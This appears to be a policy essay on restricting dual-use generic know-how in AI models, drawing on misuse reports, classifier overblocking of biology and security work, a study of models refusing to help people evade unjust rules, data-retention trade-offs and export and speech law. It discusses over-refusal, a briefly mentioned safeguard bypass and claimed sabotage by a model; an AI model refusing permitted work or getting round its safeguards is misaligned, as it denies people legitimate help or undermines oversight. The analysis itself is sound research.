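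Recognising a dangerous object doesn't guarantee a cautious answer. In an audit of 22 language models, researchers asked about each of 100 risk compounds in separate conversations. Models gave substantial operational help in 73% of cases where they had mentioned the compound's legal status when asked to identify it, and in 78% of cases where they hadn't, a difference well within the range of chance. A safeguard therefore has to link recognition of the object to the decision about whether to help with the action.

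The results have several limits. The researchers used fixed templates whose wording they had already examined during development, while real users phrase requests in far more ways. They also simulated the laboratory tools. The object side of the system also depends on past lists. In a test that replayed the dates on which regulators added compounds, structural screening caught 57 of 58 with a familiar core structure, but only 33 of 49 with a new one.

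The benchmark doesn't distinguish malicious users from innocent ones. It classifies requests as ones to withhold based on the action and the compound, but a licensed pharmacist may have good reason to order a controlled drug. The system also needs a compound to check. If someone asks why a reaction works in a small vessel but fails in a large one, without naming a substance, the system can assess only the action.

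### Where the severe content is

If dangerous knowledge were spread evenly through science, a safeguard aimed at specific knowledge would have to restrict a great deal. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. A keyword filter, made up largely of the names of dangerous agents, reduced 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 to 2,361. GPT-4.1 then graded the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent papers three times each, on 17 criteria scored from 0 to 5.

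The model gave 232 of the 1,000 papers an average of at least 3 on some criterion. If the same share holds for the other papers that passed the filter, about 1% of the whole collection would reach that score. Higher scores were much rarer, and only 13 papers reached 3 in all three groups of criteria. Severe content is therefore concentrated in a small part of the literature, which gives some support to targeting specific knowledge, because controlling that part would leave most biology alone. Generic know-how is not concentrated in this way, since nearly every laboratory has to buy supplies and find out why experiments fail.

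However, this conclusion partly results from the method. The keyword filter selected papers by agent name, so it could easily miss a paper that described a dangerous method without naming a listed agent. Sharma and colleagues graded 500 excluded papers, and these scored close to zero, which suggests that the filter missed few papers that GPT-4.1 would have scored highly. But GPT-4.1 also graded papers against traditional categories of dangerous research, and it used only titles and abstracts, while procedural detail is mostly in the methods sections. Nor does a high score mean that a paper would help anyone cause harm.

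The three runs also agreed more on some criteria than on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.78 on whether a paper involved a potential pandemic pathogen, 0.54 on methods of culture and production, and 0.33 on routes of synthesis and acquisition. So GPT-4.1 was more consistent in recognising a dangerous object than a dangerous kind of production or acquisition. This fits the results from chemistry, but the team had invented the production and acquisition criteria for the study and had not validated them. The pattern also has exceptions, since agreement on a criterion about transmission was only 0.55.

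### Five cases where intent stayed unclear

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 describes five cases of biological research in which even a full investigation did not establish what the researchers wanted. Anthropic withholds the names of people, institutions and countries, and does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus. The work could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, from both civilian and military institutions. In another case, a researcher with a credible institutional background exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several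 weeks about how a virus adapts to new hosts. Such work could help someone start a pandemic, but it could also help health authorities detect a natural one early.

The other three cases mostly got past the classifiers. In one, a customer of a reseller used Claude to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application's stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to keep it strong. The last two cases concerned toxins that might become medicines or poisons. In one of these, a researcher asked Claude to describe the materials vaguely in progress reports, which looks suspicious, although scientists also do this to protect unpublished work.

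Anthropic had more evidence than a single request, including account histories, institutional links and, in some cases, long series of messages, but it still could not determine the users' intent. It could establish that they had evaded its ban on access from certain regions, and it gave this as its reason for banning the accounts in both toxin cases. Breaking that rule is only weak evidence of a plan to hurt anyone, since people in those regions may simply want a better model.

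The person who sends the request may also have no harmful intent. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so a perfect lie detector would have cleared them. People who talk openly of harm are often unsophisticated, so a filter that looks for stated intent will mostly catch the less capable.

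Anthropic concludes that in such highly technical fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It wants to use classifiers to restrict the most dangerous content and trusted access to give vetted users the rest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in selling its models to biologists, but its conclusion follows from the cases. In the toxin research, no filter based on content could have stopped the poison without also stopping the medicine.

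### What context can add

If the wording of a request does not reveal intent, the evidence has to come from context, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the institution behind the account. For example, the man who wants to whittle a knife adds that it is for killing his sister. Context matters especially because people can split harmful work into parts that each look harmless, and because some ordinary requests, such as those of the purchasing manager in Moscow, can be recognised as misuse only when read together.

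Developers have often judged intent from little information. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorted requests into benign, dual-use and malicious using the prompt alone. It acknowledges that intent can be fairly subjective, and that its classifier sometimes labelled a request malicious when it was arguably dual-use. The paper's broader aim was to train models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing outright.

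Models don't yet apply that approach evenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave models matched sets of three prompts that differed in intent. Models responded safely to all three prompts in a set clearly less often than their average scores suggested. The study also found that keeping an answer general did not reliably make it safe. This is a particular problem for generic steps, because a general answer may be all the help the person needs. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to serious cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

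The odds formula shows how much context could help. When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a generic request gives the detector no evidence, but the account shows three independent warning signs, each ten times as common among malicious users as among innocent ones. Together they multiply the odds by 1,000, which raises the probability of malicious intent from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Knowing the object had the same effect in the earlier example. Three more such signs would bring the odds to about even.

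In practice, suspicious signs are seldom independent, so multiplying their weights overstates the case against a person. Someone who hides their location for a harmless reason will probably show several of these signs at once. Institutional affiliation is also an uncertain guide. Working in a hospital laboratory is usually a good reason for trust, but Soviet weapons scientists also worked at recognised institutes. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated such an affiliation as proof of danger would have punished most of those scientists for where they worked. The National Research Council was similarly concerned that polygraphs may wrongly fail truthful people from stigmatised groups.

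Long histories also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks a session 1,000 times, and each check has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of innocent sessions will set it off at least once (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested for this problem on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which ran to about a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Its monitor, which reads a model's internal activity as it works, rarely flagged them. Classifiers that judged a whole session at once flagged even fewer, although the researchers tested them differently. Long sessions therefore don't have to produce many false alarms. However, the study only covers cyber misuse, where attacks involve technical actions that a monitor can detect. A series of questions about suppliers and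 tanks may contain much less to detect.

Context seems most useful once something specific has already raised the odds that a request is dangerous. If the developer relied on context alone, it would have to be extremely accurate, because vast numbers of people need ordinary help, and the developer would have to monitor all of them.

### The price in privacy

Judging a request by its history requires storing that history. Many businesses had agreements that developers would keep none of their data. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required most of these businesses to accept 30 days of storage for prompts and answers if they want to use Anthropic's most capable models. The company says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It already stored consumers' conversations. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the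 retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Many customers found this hard to accept, particularly in regulated industries. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold material that few outsiders may lawfully see, however careful the review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a compromise. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search it for patterns across sessions and accounts. The customer's own staff review any flags.

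OpenAI has taken a different route, planning a system called Private Safety Processing that is meant to find patterns across related interactions without OpenAI keeping the content. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while its existing safeguards for customers with no data retention assess each interaction separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that outsiders could not check this until OpenAI published a technical paper, planned for September.

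Consumers also have reasons for privacy, since they ask models about illnesses, debts and marriages. OpenAI argues that such conversations deserve strong protection, but makes exceptions for automated monitoring of serious misuse and human review of the most severe risks. If more kinds of request can trigger a review, reviewers will read more private conversations. In the first invented example, reviewing every flagged request would mean reading about 11,000 requests from innocent people for each malicious one.

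Technical protections can reduce this drawback, but they also change who can act on a warning. A bank whose login details have been stolen has every reason to investigate the flags it receives, but if a company is itself misusing the model, a system that sends flags only to the customer will alert only the company responsible for the misuse.

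## What legitimate work is lost when generic steps are restricted?

Flagging 5,000 innocent requests may do almost no harm or a lot, depending on who sent them. A student with a biology question can look it up in a textbook, but a chemist in the middle of a project may lose a week of work. Restricting generic steps would affect people in nearly every line of work, some of whom have nowhere else to ask.

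### Who needs the four steps

Small laboratories and rural clinics often can't afford the buyers that large companies and universities employ, so their scientists and nurses have to find suppliers, compare quotes and fill in forms on top of their other work. A model can do much of this work, as one did for the procurement manager in Moscow, but a rule against such help would affect far more people like these scientists and nurses than people like him.

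Process engineers work out how to make medicines, food, paint and batteries at scale. A new vaccine helps few people until somebody can make it in bulk. Companies often keep their scale-up methods secret, so an engineer at a small firm may have few places to look for advice.

Debugging has the most users, since everyone whose code or experiment fails needs it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model found the cause of a rare crash in the investment firm Millennium's internal systems that its engineers had failed to explain for several years. A company picks its best stories for a launch, but most of the value of debugging probably comes from millions of smaller, unreported repairs.

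Fewer people have lawful reasons to avoid detection, but they include journalists protecting their sources' identities, dissidents hiding from police in repressive states, and people keeping their new addresses from abusive former partners. Security testers also try to get into a client's network unnoticed, because the client wants to know whether its staff would spot a real intruder.

This step is the most likely of the four to be more common in dangerous tasks than in lawful ones, which might make it the best one to restrict, but many of its lawful users have few alternatives. A woman planning to leave a violent husband can't ask around freely, and neither can a dissident who doesn't know which friends to trust. A fugitive could also tell the model the same story as either of them.

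### Two months of blocked biology questions

The best-documented case of a developer restricting more than it wanted to is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched the model on 9 June 2026, it went further and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried that well-resourced malicious actors would use its models for very risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. On one gene therapy task, they beat specialised protein models without any specific training, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

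The safeguards as a whole, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The average doesn't show how the interruptions are distributed among users. Suppose 100 people each have 20 sessions, and the safeguards trigger in 100 of the 2,000. Each person might have one interrupted session, which is a nuisance. Alternatively, five biologists might have all their sessions interrupted, making the model useless to them, while the other 95 people have no interruptions.

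In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes being one of the few users whose legitimate work was flagged. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from RNA data, and he wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. He wrote a detailed plan with instructions for testing, but the safeguards immediately flagged it and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Programmers translate code all the time, but salmon is a biology program, and that was presumably enough to trigger the classifier.

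Other users had similar trouble. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some sessions stopped mid-task and that the overblocking became a running joke.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from. It described harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Most questions about test results, symptoms and school biology should now get through, and Anthropic expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

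Anthropic also kept a safety margin, though a smaller one, because no classifier separates harmless from harmful requests perfectly. With the margin, a small error or a mildly successful trick usually lets through a harmless request instead of a harmful one.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it described the figure as the fall in fallbacks for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These could be quite different numbers, because a working virologist's blocked requests count towards only the first.

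Anthropic also didn't publish how many harmful requests get past the new classifier. It said only that it had verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. As the polygraph example showed, a developer can reduce false positives by getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or by flagging fewer requests overall. Outsiders need the share of harmful requests missed to know which happened. Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, so it probably did get better at distinguishing requests, but outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from this.

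### Routine debugging and security work

In cybersecurity, a safeguard has interfered with debugging. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline until 1 July. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had done only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, including the work the model did here.

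In Anthropic's own tests, the bypass gave almost no uplift over other available models. The company still trained a new classifier that stops it in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic may have had little choice, since it was working with the government to get the model back online. But many programmers faced extra interruptions so that Anthropic could block something other models would do anyway. The main benefit was probably a wider margin against more serious bypasses, and Anthropic gives no figure for that benefit or for the extra interruptions.

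When Anthropic explained the cybersecurity classifiers in more detail in early July, it listed debugging as a benign use, so any block there is an error or part of the safety margin. The classifiers also block a large fraction of what Anthropic calls low-risk dual-use work, which tends to help defenders more than attackers. Security testers lose the most because much of their daily work imitates an attack, and Anthropic expects to block that work until it can better confirm who is authorised to do it.

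Anthropic prohibits all help with evading a network's defences. It acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evasion too, but argues that attackers gain far more from such help. This test is sensible and resembles the value ratio from the first section, but Anthropic doesn't publish the estimates behind it.

With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interruptions per session from these safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change. The company now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, which means it allows some requests that it blocked in July. This is encouraging for defenders, but it also suggests that the original policy restricted their work more than necessary.

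### Rules that people have good reason to break

Helping someone avoid detection often means helping them break a rule, and some rules are bad. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models take this into account. They define "blind refusal" as refusing to help someone get around a rule without considering whether the rule is defensible.

The researchers had a model write 1,290 short requests from people who wanted help breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was just and the authority applied it fairly, so a model should decline. In the other cases, there was a reason to disobey: the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unfair or absurd, the authority applied it unfairly, or the person had good grounds for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, and one case involved a journalist under authoritarian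 censorship. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, and two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200.

The team then gave the requests to 18 model versions from seven families and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained help the person could act on. Two human reviewers agreed closely with its judgments on this point. The control figure in the second row of the table comes from subtracting the published gap.

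| | Helped evade a bad rule | Helped evade a sound rule |
|---|---|---|
| **All models, all cases** | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| **All models, cases needing no dangerous knowledge** | 40.4% | about 7% |
| **Grok-4, all cases** | 58.0% | 33.5% |

The models declined about three quarters of the requests to get around bad rules. Even excluding requests that called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, they declined about 60%. They often declined after discussing whether the rule should be obeyed, so they hadn't simply overlooked the issue.

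The models could tell bad rules from sound ones to some extent, though, since they were almost six times as likely to help people who faced bad ones. Grok-4 helped the most people with bad rules, but it was only 1.7 times as likely to help them as people with sound ones, so it was more permissive rather than better at telling the cases apart. At the other extreme, the GPT-5.4 models helped in only 8% to 11% of the bad-rule cases.

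The 75% figure probably overstates how often the models were wrong. Pattison and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it doesn't help the person do what they asked, even if it offers sympathy, general information or a legal route. A tenant may be better off with a referral to a lawyer than with advice on deceiving the landlord. The researchers also stipulated that each story was true. In practice, a model has only the user's account, and people who want to evade a sound rule will often describe it as unjust. Even a model with perfect moral judgement would sometimes have to decline because it couldn't check the facts.

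These objections are weaker where being caught would be dangerous and no lawful route exists, as with the censored journalist, who can't appeal to the censor. The study covers rule-breaking in general and has no separate result for people hiding from a violent partner or a repressive state, whom a refusal might harm most.

### How much worse is a weaker answer?

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, and its own test results suggest that this is right for coding, where the loss from a fallback is fairly small. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is offered only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with an Opus model taking over when the safeguards triggered. Opus 5 alone scored 52.3%. If the gap between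 Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 isn't due to chance, the safeguards prevented about one success in twelve. Patro's experience also fits a modest loss, since he had already rewritten several other programs fairly smoothly with Opus models, and the new version of salmon was eventually written.

Someone asking about a blood test probably loses very little, but the loss is probably much larger in research biology. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to particular targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the protein design comparison is with the field rather than with Opus. Still, they suggest that a weaker model is a poor substitute in the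 fields that Anthropic still restricts. The loss is hard to avoid because the ability that makes the stronger model valuable to a drug designer is also the reason for restricting it.

After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the rest of the conversation also stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those that its biology classifier stops before the model answers, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

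Software developers who connect their own programs to the model can fare worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that their flagged requests got only a refusal unless they had set up a fallback, which a small company may not have done.

A visible fallback at least tells people that they are getting a different model. Without that notice, they may start to suspect every bad answer. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that in November 2026 some machine-learning researchers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when people use the model, but had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. A user can't easily tell such a limit from an ordinary mistake. One researcher who complained now sends his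 Claude work to rival models. When users can switch this easily, one company's restriction does less to disrupt their work and less to protect the public.

### Who bears the loss

A large drug company that loses access to one model can apply for special access, hire consultants or build its own tools. Independent researchers have fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but offers less restricted access only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. A retired virologist or a scientist between jobs might be trustworthy and still not qualify.

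Access can also depend on location. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. Neither a virologist in Paris nor one in Kinshasa could use it, but the one in Kinshasa probably had fewer colleagues nearby and less money for other help. Virology is also especially useful where infectious diseases are common, so the restriction could do the most harm in the places that most need virologists' work, though nobody seems to have measured this.

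How much a safeguard hurts defenders of computer networks depends on how much it slows attackers. Defenders may not be worse off if it slows both sides equally, but it slows only defenders if they follow the rules while attackers use stolen accounts or other models. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that security experts warned of this kind of backlash when the government restricted the model in June. Defenders had more reason to worry about that order than about the classifiers, which still allow much routine security work.

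### Is a temporary cost acceptable?

Anthropic's main defence is that it would otherwise have kept Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 lost almost nothing she had before the launch, and people in other fields gained a better model. The possible harm was also catastrophic, while the restriction mostly caused inconvenience.

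Righetti estimates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year without new safeguards, which allows a rough test of this argument. Suppose a broad biology block prevented a tenth of these deaths, or 1,200 a year, but also sent 100 million everyday questions a year to a weaker model, each time delaying someone by five minutes. If each death takes away 40 years of life, the block would save 48,000 years of life annually and use up about 950 years of people's time. The inconvenience would have to be about fifty times as great to outweigh the benefit, so on these assumptions Anthropic was right to accept the inconvenience.

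The result changes if the block also slows research. A one-year delay to a treatment that saves 2,000 lives a year would cause more deaths than the block prevented. Whether the block saves lives overall therefore depends mainly on a small number of research projects, and much less on the everyday questions that most of the jokes were about.

Researchers have also been affected for longer than students and patients, who had to wait about two months for the August revision. The current help page, which also covers Fable 5.2, still doesn't recommend Fable models for professional biology or drug development.

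The risk of catastrophe is also a much weaker reason to restrict generic steps on their own. Anthropic restricted a subject in which its tests had shown significant uplift towards a weapon. Debugging help may matter a great deal to someone building such a weapon, but a safeguard can refuse it to them and still allow it for people who repair accounting software. Blocking those people too would prevent a great deal of legitimate work and hardly any more deaths.

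Better data could settle much of this. Developers could run the same test on a classifier before and after each revision, and publish both the share of harmful requests it misses and its false positive rate. They could also break down the false positives by occupation and country, and survey flagged users about whether the weaker answer was good enough or they gave up. If more qualified laboratories apply for trusted access than a developer can admit at first, it could choose among them by lottery, then measure the loss in research by comparing how the winners' and losers' projects progress over the following year.

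## How does the law treat knowledge that serves many purposes?

Legislators had to decide how much lawful activity to restrict to prevent crime long before AI developers faced the same choice. Chemistry teachers, exporters, aid workers and bank customers all know or do things that could help a criminal, and no legislature could ban all of this. Lawmakers have instead used four tests, based on the content of the knowledge, the intent of the person sharing it, the identity of the person receiving it, or the generic act. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describes a similar split in how officials and researchers define "dual-use", with some definitions describing the technology and others depending on its context or users.

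### Export rules and the decisive part

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a 1996 agreement among about forty countries to control exports of arms and dual-use goods. It isn't a treaty, so each member applies the agreed lists through its own law. The EU does this through the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), which also covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological controls agreed elsewhere.

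The lists cover know-how as well as goods, and call it "technology". Most entries control only technology that is "required", which the Arrangement defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". US export regulations give the example of a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. With production methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a product that runs at up to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400. Only D and E are "required", so the rule does not control A, B and C, even though the manufacturer uses all five to make the controlled product.

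This leaves most generic know-how uncontrolled. An earlier edition of the EU list, reproduced by EU Monitor, also exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed to install, run, maintain or repair goods that are uncontrolled or authorised for export. A lot of lawful debugging falls under the exemption for maintenance and repair. These exemptions are in the list's general notes, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to those notes.

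The number of lawful uses doesn't matter to this test. Required technology stays under control even when someone applies it to uncontrolled goods, so method D would still need a licence if a hundred harmless products used it. Even if D had great breadth and a small harmful share, regulators would control it because of how much it adds to a dangerous capability, a criterion close to the idea of uplift.

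The test works less well when a programme already has the decisive part and lacks something else. The Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had the designers' protocols and still needed five years, much of it to adapt the process to local conditions. A group in that position already has D and E, so a rule that exempts A, B and C exempts the knowledge the group is missing.

Experts also have to set a threshold, which becomes outdated as technology improves. Robert Rosner observes in the preface to Harris's volume that what counts as high precision soon becomes ordinary, and that a well-funded terrorist group could already afford a workshop of very precise machine tools. The rules also exempt public information, so they can protect only knowledge that is still scarce.

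### How a rule about hacking tools caught security researchers

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries added controls meant to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" by what it does, roughly as software that gets past a computer's monitoring or protections and takes data, changes data or alters how a program runs. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

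Security researchers do much of the same work as spies. Someone who finds a flaw often has to write code that demonstrates it and send the details to a manufacturer in another country. When the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement the controls in May 2015, researchers and companies objected that reporting a flaw could require an export licence. A multinational company might have needed one for its own staff to discuss a flaw with each other. HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department never put the proposal into force, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

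In December 2017 the members agreed to exclude technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so the exclusion depends on purpose and recipient as much as on content. They also narrowed the wording on software. The final US version did not take effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

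The members wanted to control a small trade in surveillance tools, but they defined those tools by operations that defenders perform every day. This is some evidence that a test based on content goes wrong when the content is a generic step.

### Teaching someone who means harm

US federal law on teaching bomb-making depends on the speaker's state of mind. Congress passed 18 U.S.C. 842(p) in 1999, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* reproduces the text. The statute covers anyone who teaches how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information on how to do so. Branch (A) requires the speaker to intend that someone use the teaching or information for a federal crime of violence. Branch (B) requires only that the speaker know the particular recipient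 intends to use it that way.

Because the speaker's state of mind separates crimes from lawful teaching, the statute can cover information that miners, demolition crews and chemistry students also need. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Bomb-Making Online* that the text mentions only making and using, but a court might read it to cover generic steps too, such as where to get ingredients or how to escape afterwards. If a court didn't, prosecutors could probably still charge such advice as conspiracy or aiding and abetting.

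The main decision on branch (B) is the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025). Arthur sold manuals and training in armed resistance to the government. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents had come to the informant's house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house, including with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and the trial judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching.

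On appeal, Arthur argued that the statute was broad enough to punish a large amount of protected speech. Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that teaching someone while knowing that the person plans violence is mostly "speech integral to criminal conduct", one of the few kinds of speech that the US Constitution doesn't protect. They compared it to handing over finished explosives, and reasoned that without the teaching the other person would lack the means to commit the crime.

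They also read the knowledge requirement narrowly. Suppose an author sends a book on explosives to ten people, and one later writes back that he will use it for violence. The author has not violated branch (B), because the author learned of the reader's intent only after sending the book.

The judges' comparison with handing over explosives in effect treats the uplift as total, as if the recipient couldn't have learned the same things elsewhere. Judge Roger Gregory's dissent, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make...* (2025), cites a 1997 Justice Department report which found that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions from reference books or the internet. That finding weakens the argument that such information is indispensable, though it hardly excuses Arthur, who personally taught his student for hours.

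Gregory's main objection was that knowledge is too easy to prove, since courts can infer it from deliberate ignorance. He imagined a physics professor who gets a letter before a lecture on combustion from a would-be listener with violent plans. A prosecutor might argue that the professor knew of the listener's plans. Even if no jury would convict, a cautious professor might cancel the lecture. The majority called similar examples far-fetched and noted that this was apparently one of the first prosecutions under branch (B) in 26 years. That record suggests prosecutors rarely use the law, but it doesn't show how many lectures people have cancelled because of it.

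A month later, the same court threw out the convictions of Ali Al-Timimi, a religious teacher who had urged followers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to go abroad for combat training and join the fighting. Judge James Wynn reasoned in his opinion, listed as *Acquittal on Appeal* (2026), that the government may not imprison people for speech outside a few narrow categories. Unlike Arthur, Al-Timimi had offered no operational help with any particular crime.

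This scheme is harder to apply to information published to everyone. In May 2026 a grand jury indicted a Missouri man who had posted explosives videos on public accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives*, one charge is distributing information about manufacturing explosives, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had downloaded the videos and built devices consistent with them. No court has yet tested these allegations. The devices failed. Military Times' *Sapper-turned-influencer charged for bomb-making tutorials* (2026) reports that the attacker drove a truck into a crowd and killed 14 people.

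The majority in Arthur's case suggested that branch (A) fits broad publication better. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the speaker wanted viewers to commit violence. The Army Times version of the same article quotes a blogger who expects them to struggle to prove this, because the videos covered the chemistry and never called for violence.

### Volokh's case against intent tests

The law professor Eugene Volokh expected this difficulty. His *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) treats information that helps criminals as a dual-use product, like guns or chemicals, whose distributor usually can't tell which customers will misuse it. One of his examples is a manual for contract killers that sold about 13,000 copies. One court counted a single reader who had used it to kill, and Volokh suspects that most of the others just enjoyed the fantasy. If so, only a tiny share of readers misused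 even a book entirely about murder.

Volokh thinks intent is mostly unworkable as a way to separate good speakers from bad ones. People publish dangerous information because they want crimes to happen, but also to inform or entertain, make money, defy censors, or help a friend who is a criminal. Only those who want the crimes to happen intend them in the strict sense. The publisher of the killers' manual may have sincerely hoped that no customer would use it, if only to stay out of court.

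People with any of these motives can write the same words, so jurors have to guess the motive, and they tend to think the worst of people whose politics they dislike. Often the best objective evidence of motive is what someone has said before. An author who describes how growers produce marijuana would therefore be in more legal danger if she had campaigned to legalise it than if she had supported the drug laws.

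Volokh would let the government restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in three situations:

- The speaker tells only a few people, and knows that they are likely to use the information to commit a crime or escape punishment.
- The information has virtually no lawful use even when published widely, as with other people's passwords.
- The information helps to cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

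He is confident only about speech to a few known criminals. He expects that an exception for extraordinary harm would suppress some valuable speech and could lead to broader restrictions later.

In his post on the bomb-making statute at The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh concludes that branch (B) is constitutional and branch (A) is not, even though branch (A) requires the worse state of mind. Under branch (B), a speaker helps one listener with a known plan, so the information has only one likely use, whereas the audience under branch (A) may be thousands of people with many uses for it. Volokh gives the example of a retired burglar who tells a friend planning a burglary how to get past an alarm, while sincerely hoping that the friend will give up the plan. The advice helps the crime just as much as if the burglar wanted it to happen.

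All four generic operations have substantial lawful uses, so on Volokh's view the government could restrict help with them only when the speaker knows what the listener is planning, or when the help contributes substantially to something like a biological attack. This standard seems roughly right for governments, because they can imprison people for what they say.

Volokh also doubts that bans achieve much once information is online. After a lawsuit took the killers' manual off the market, people who opposed censorship posted free copies, and the manual became easier to get.

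### Lawful skills for listed groups

A test based on who receives the information avoids the need to assess the information itself or guess at motives. US law forbids knowingly giving "material support" to any foreign organisation the government has designated as terrorist. According to *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, this support includes training and expert advice as well as money, safehouses and false documents.

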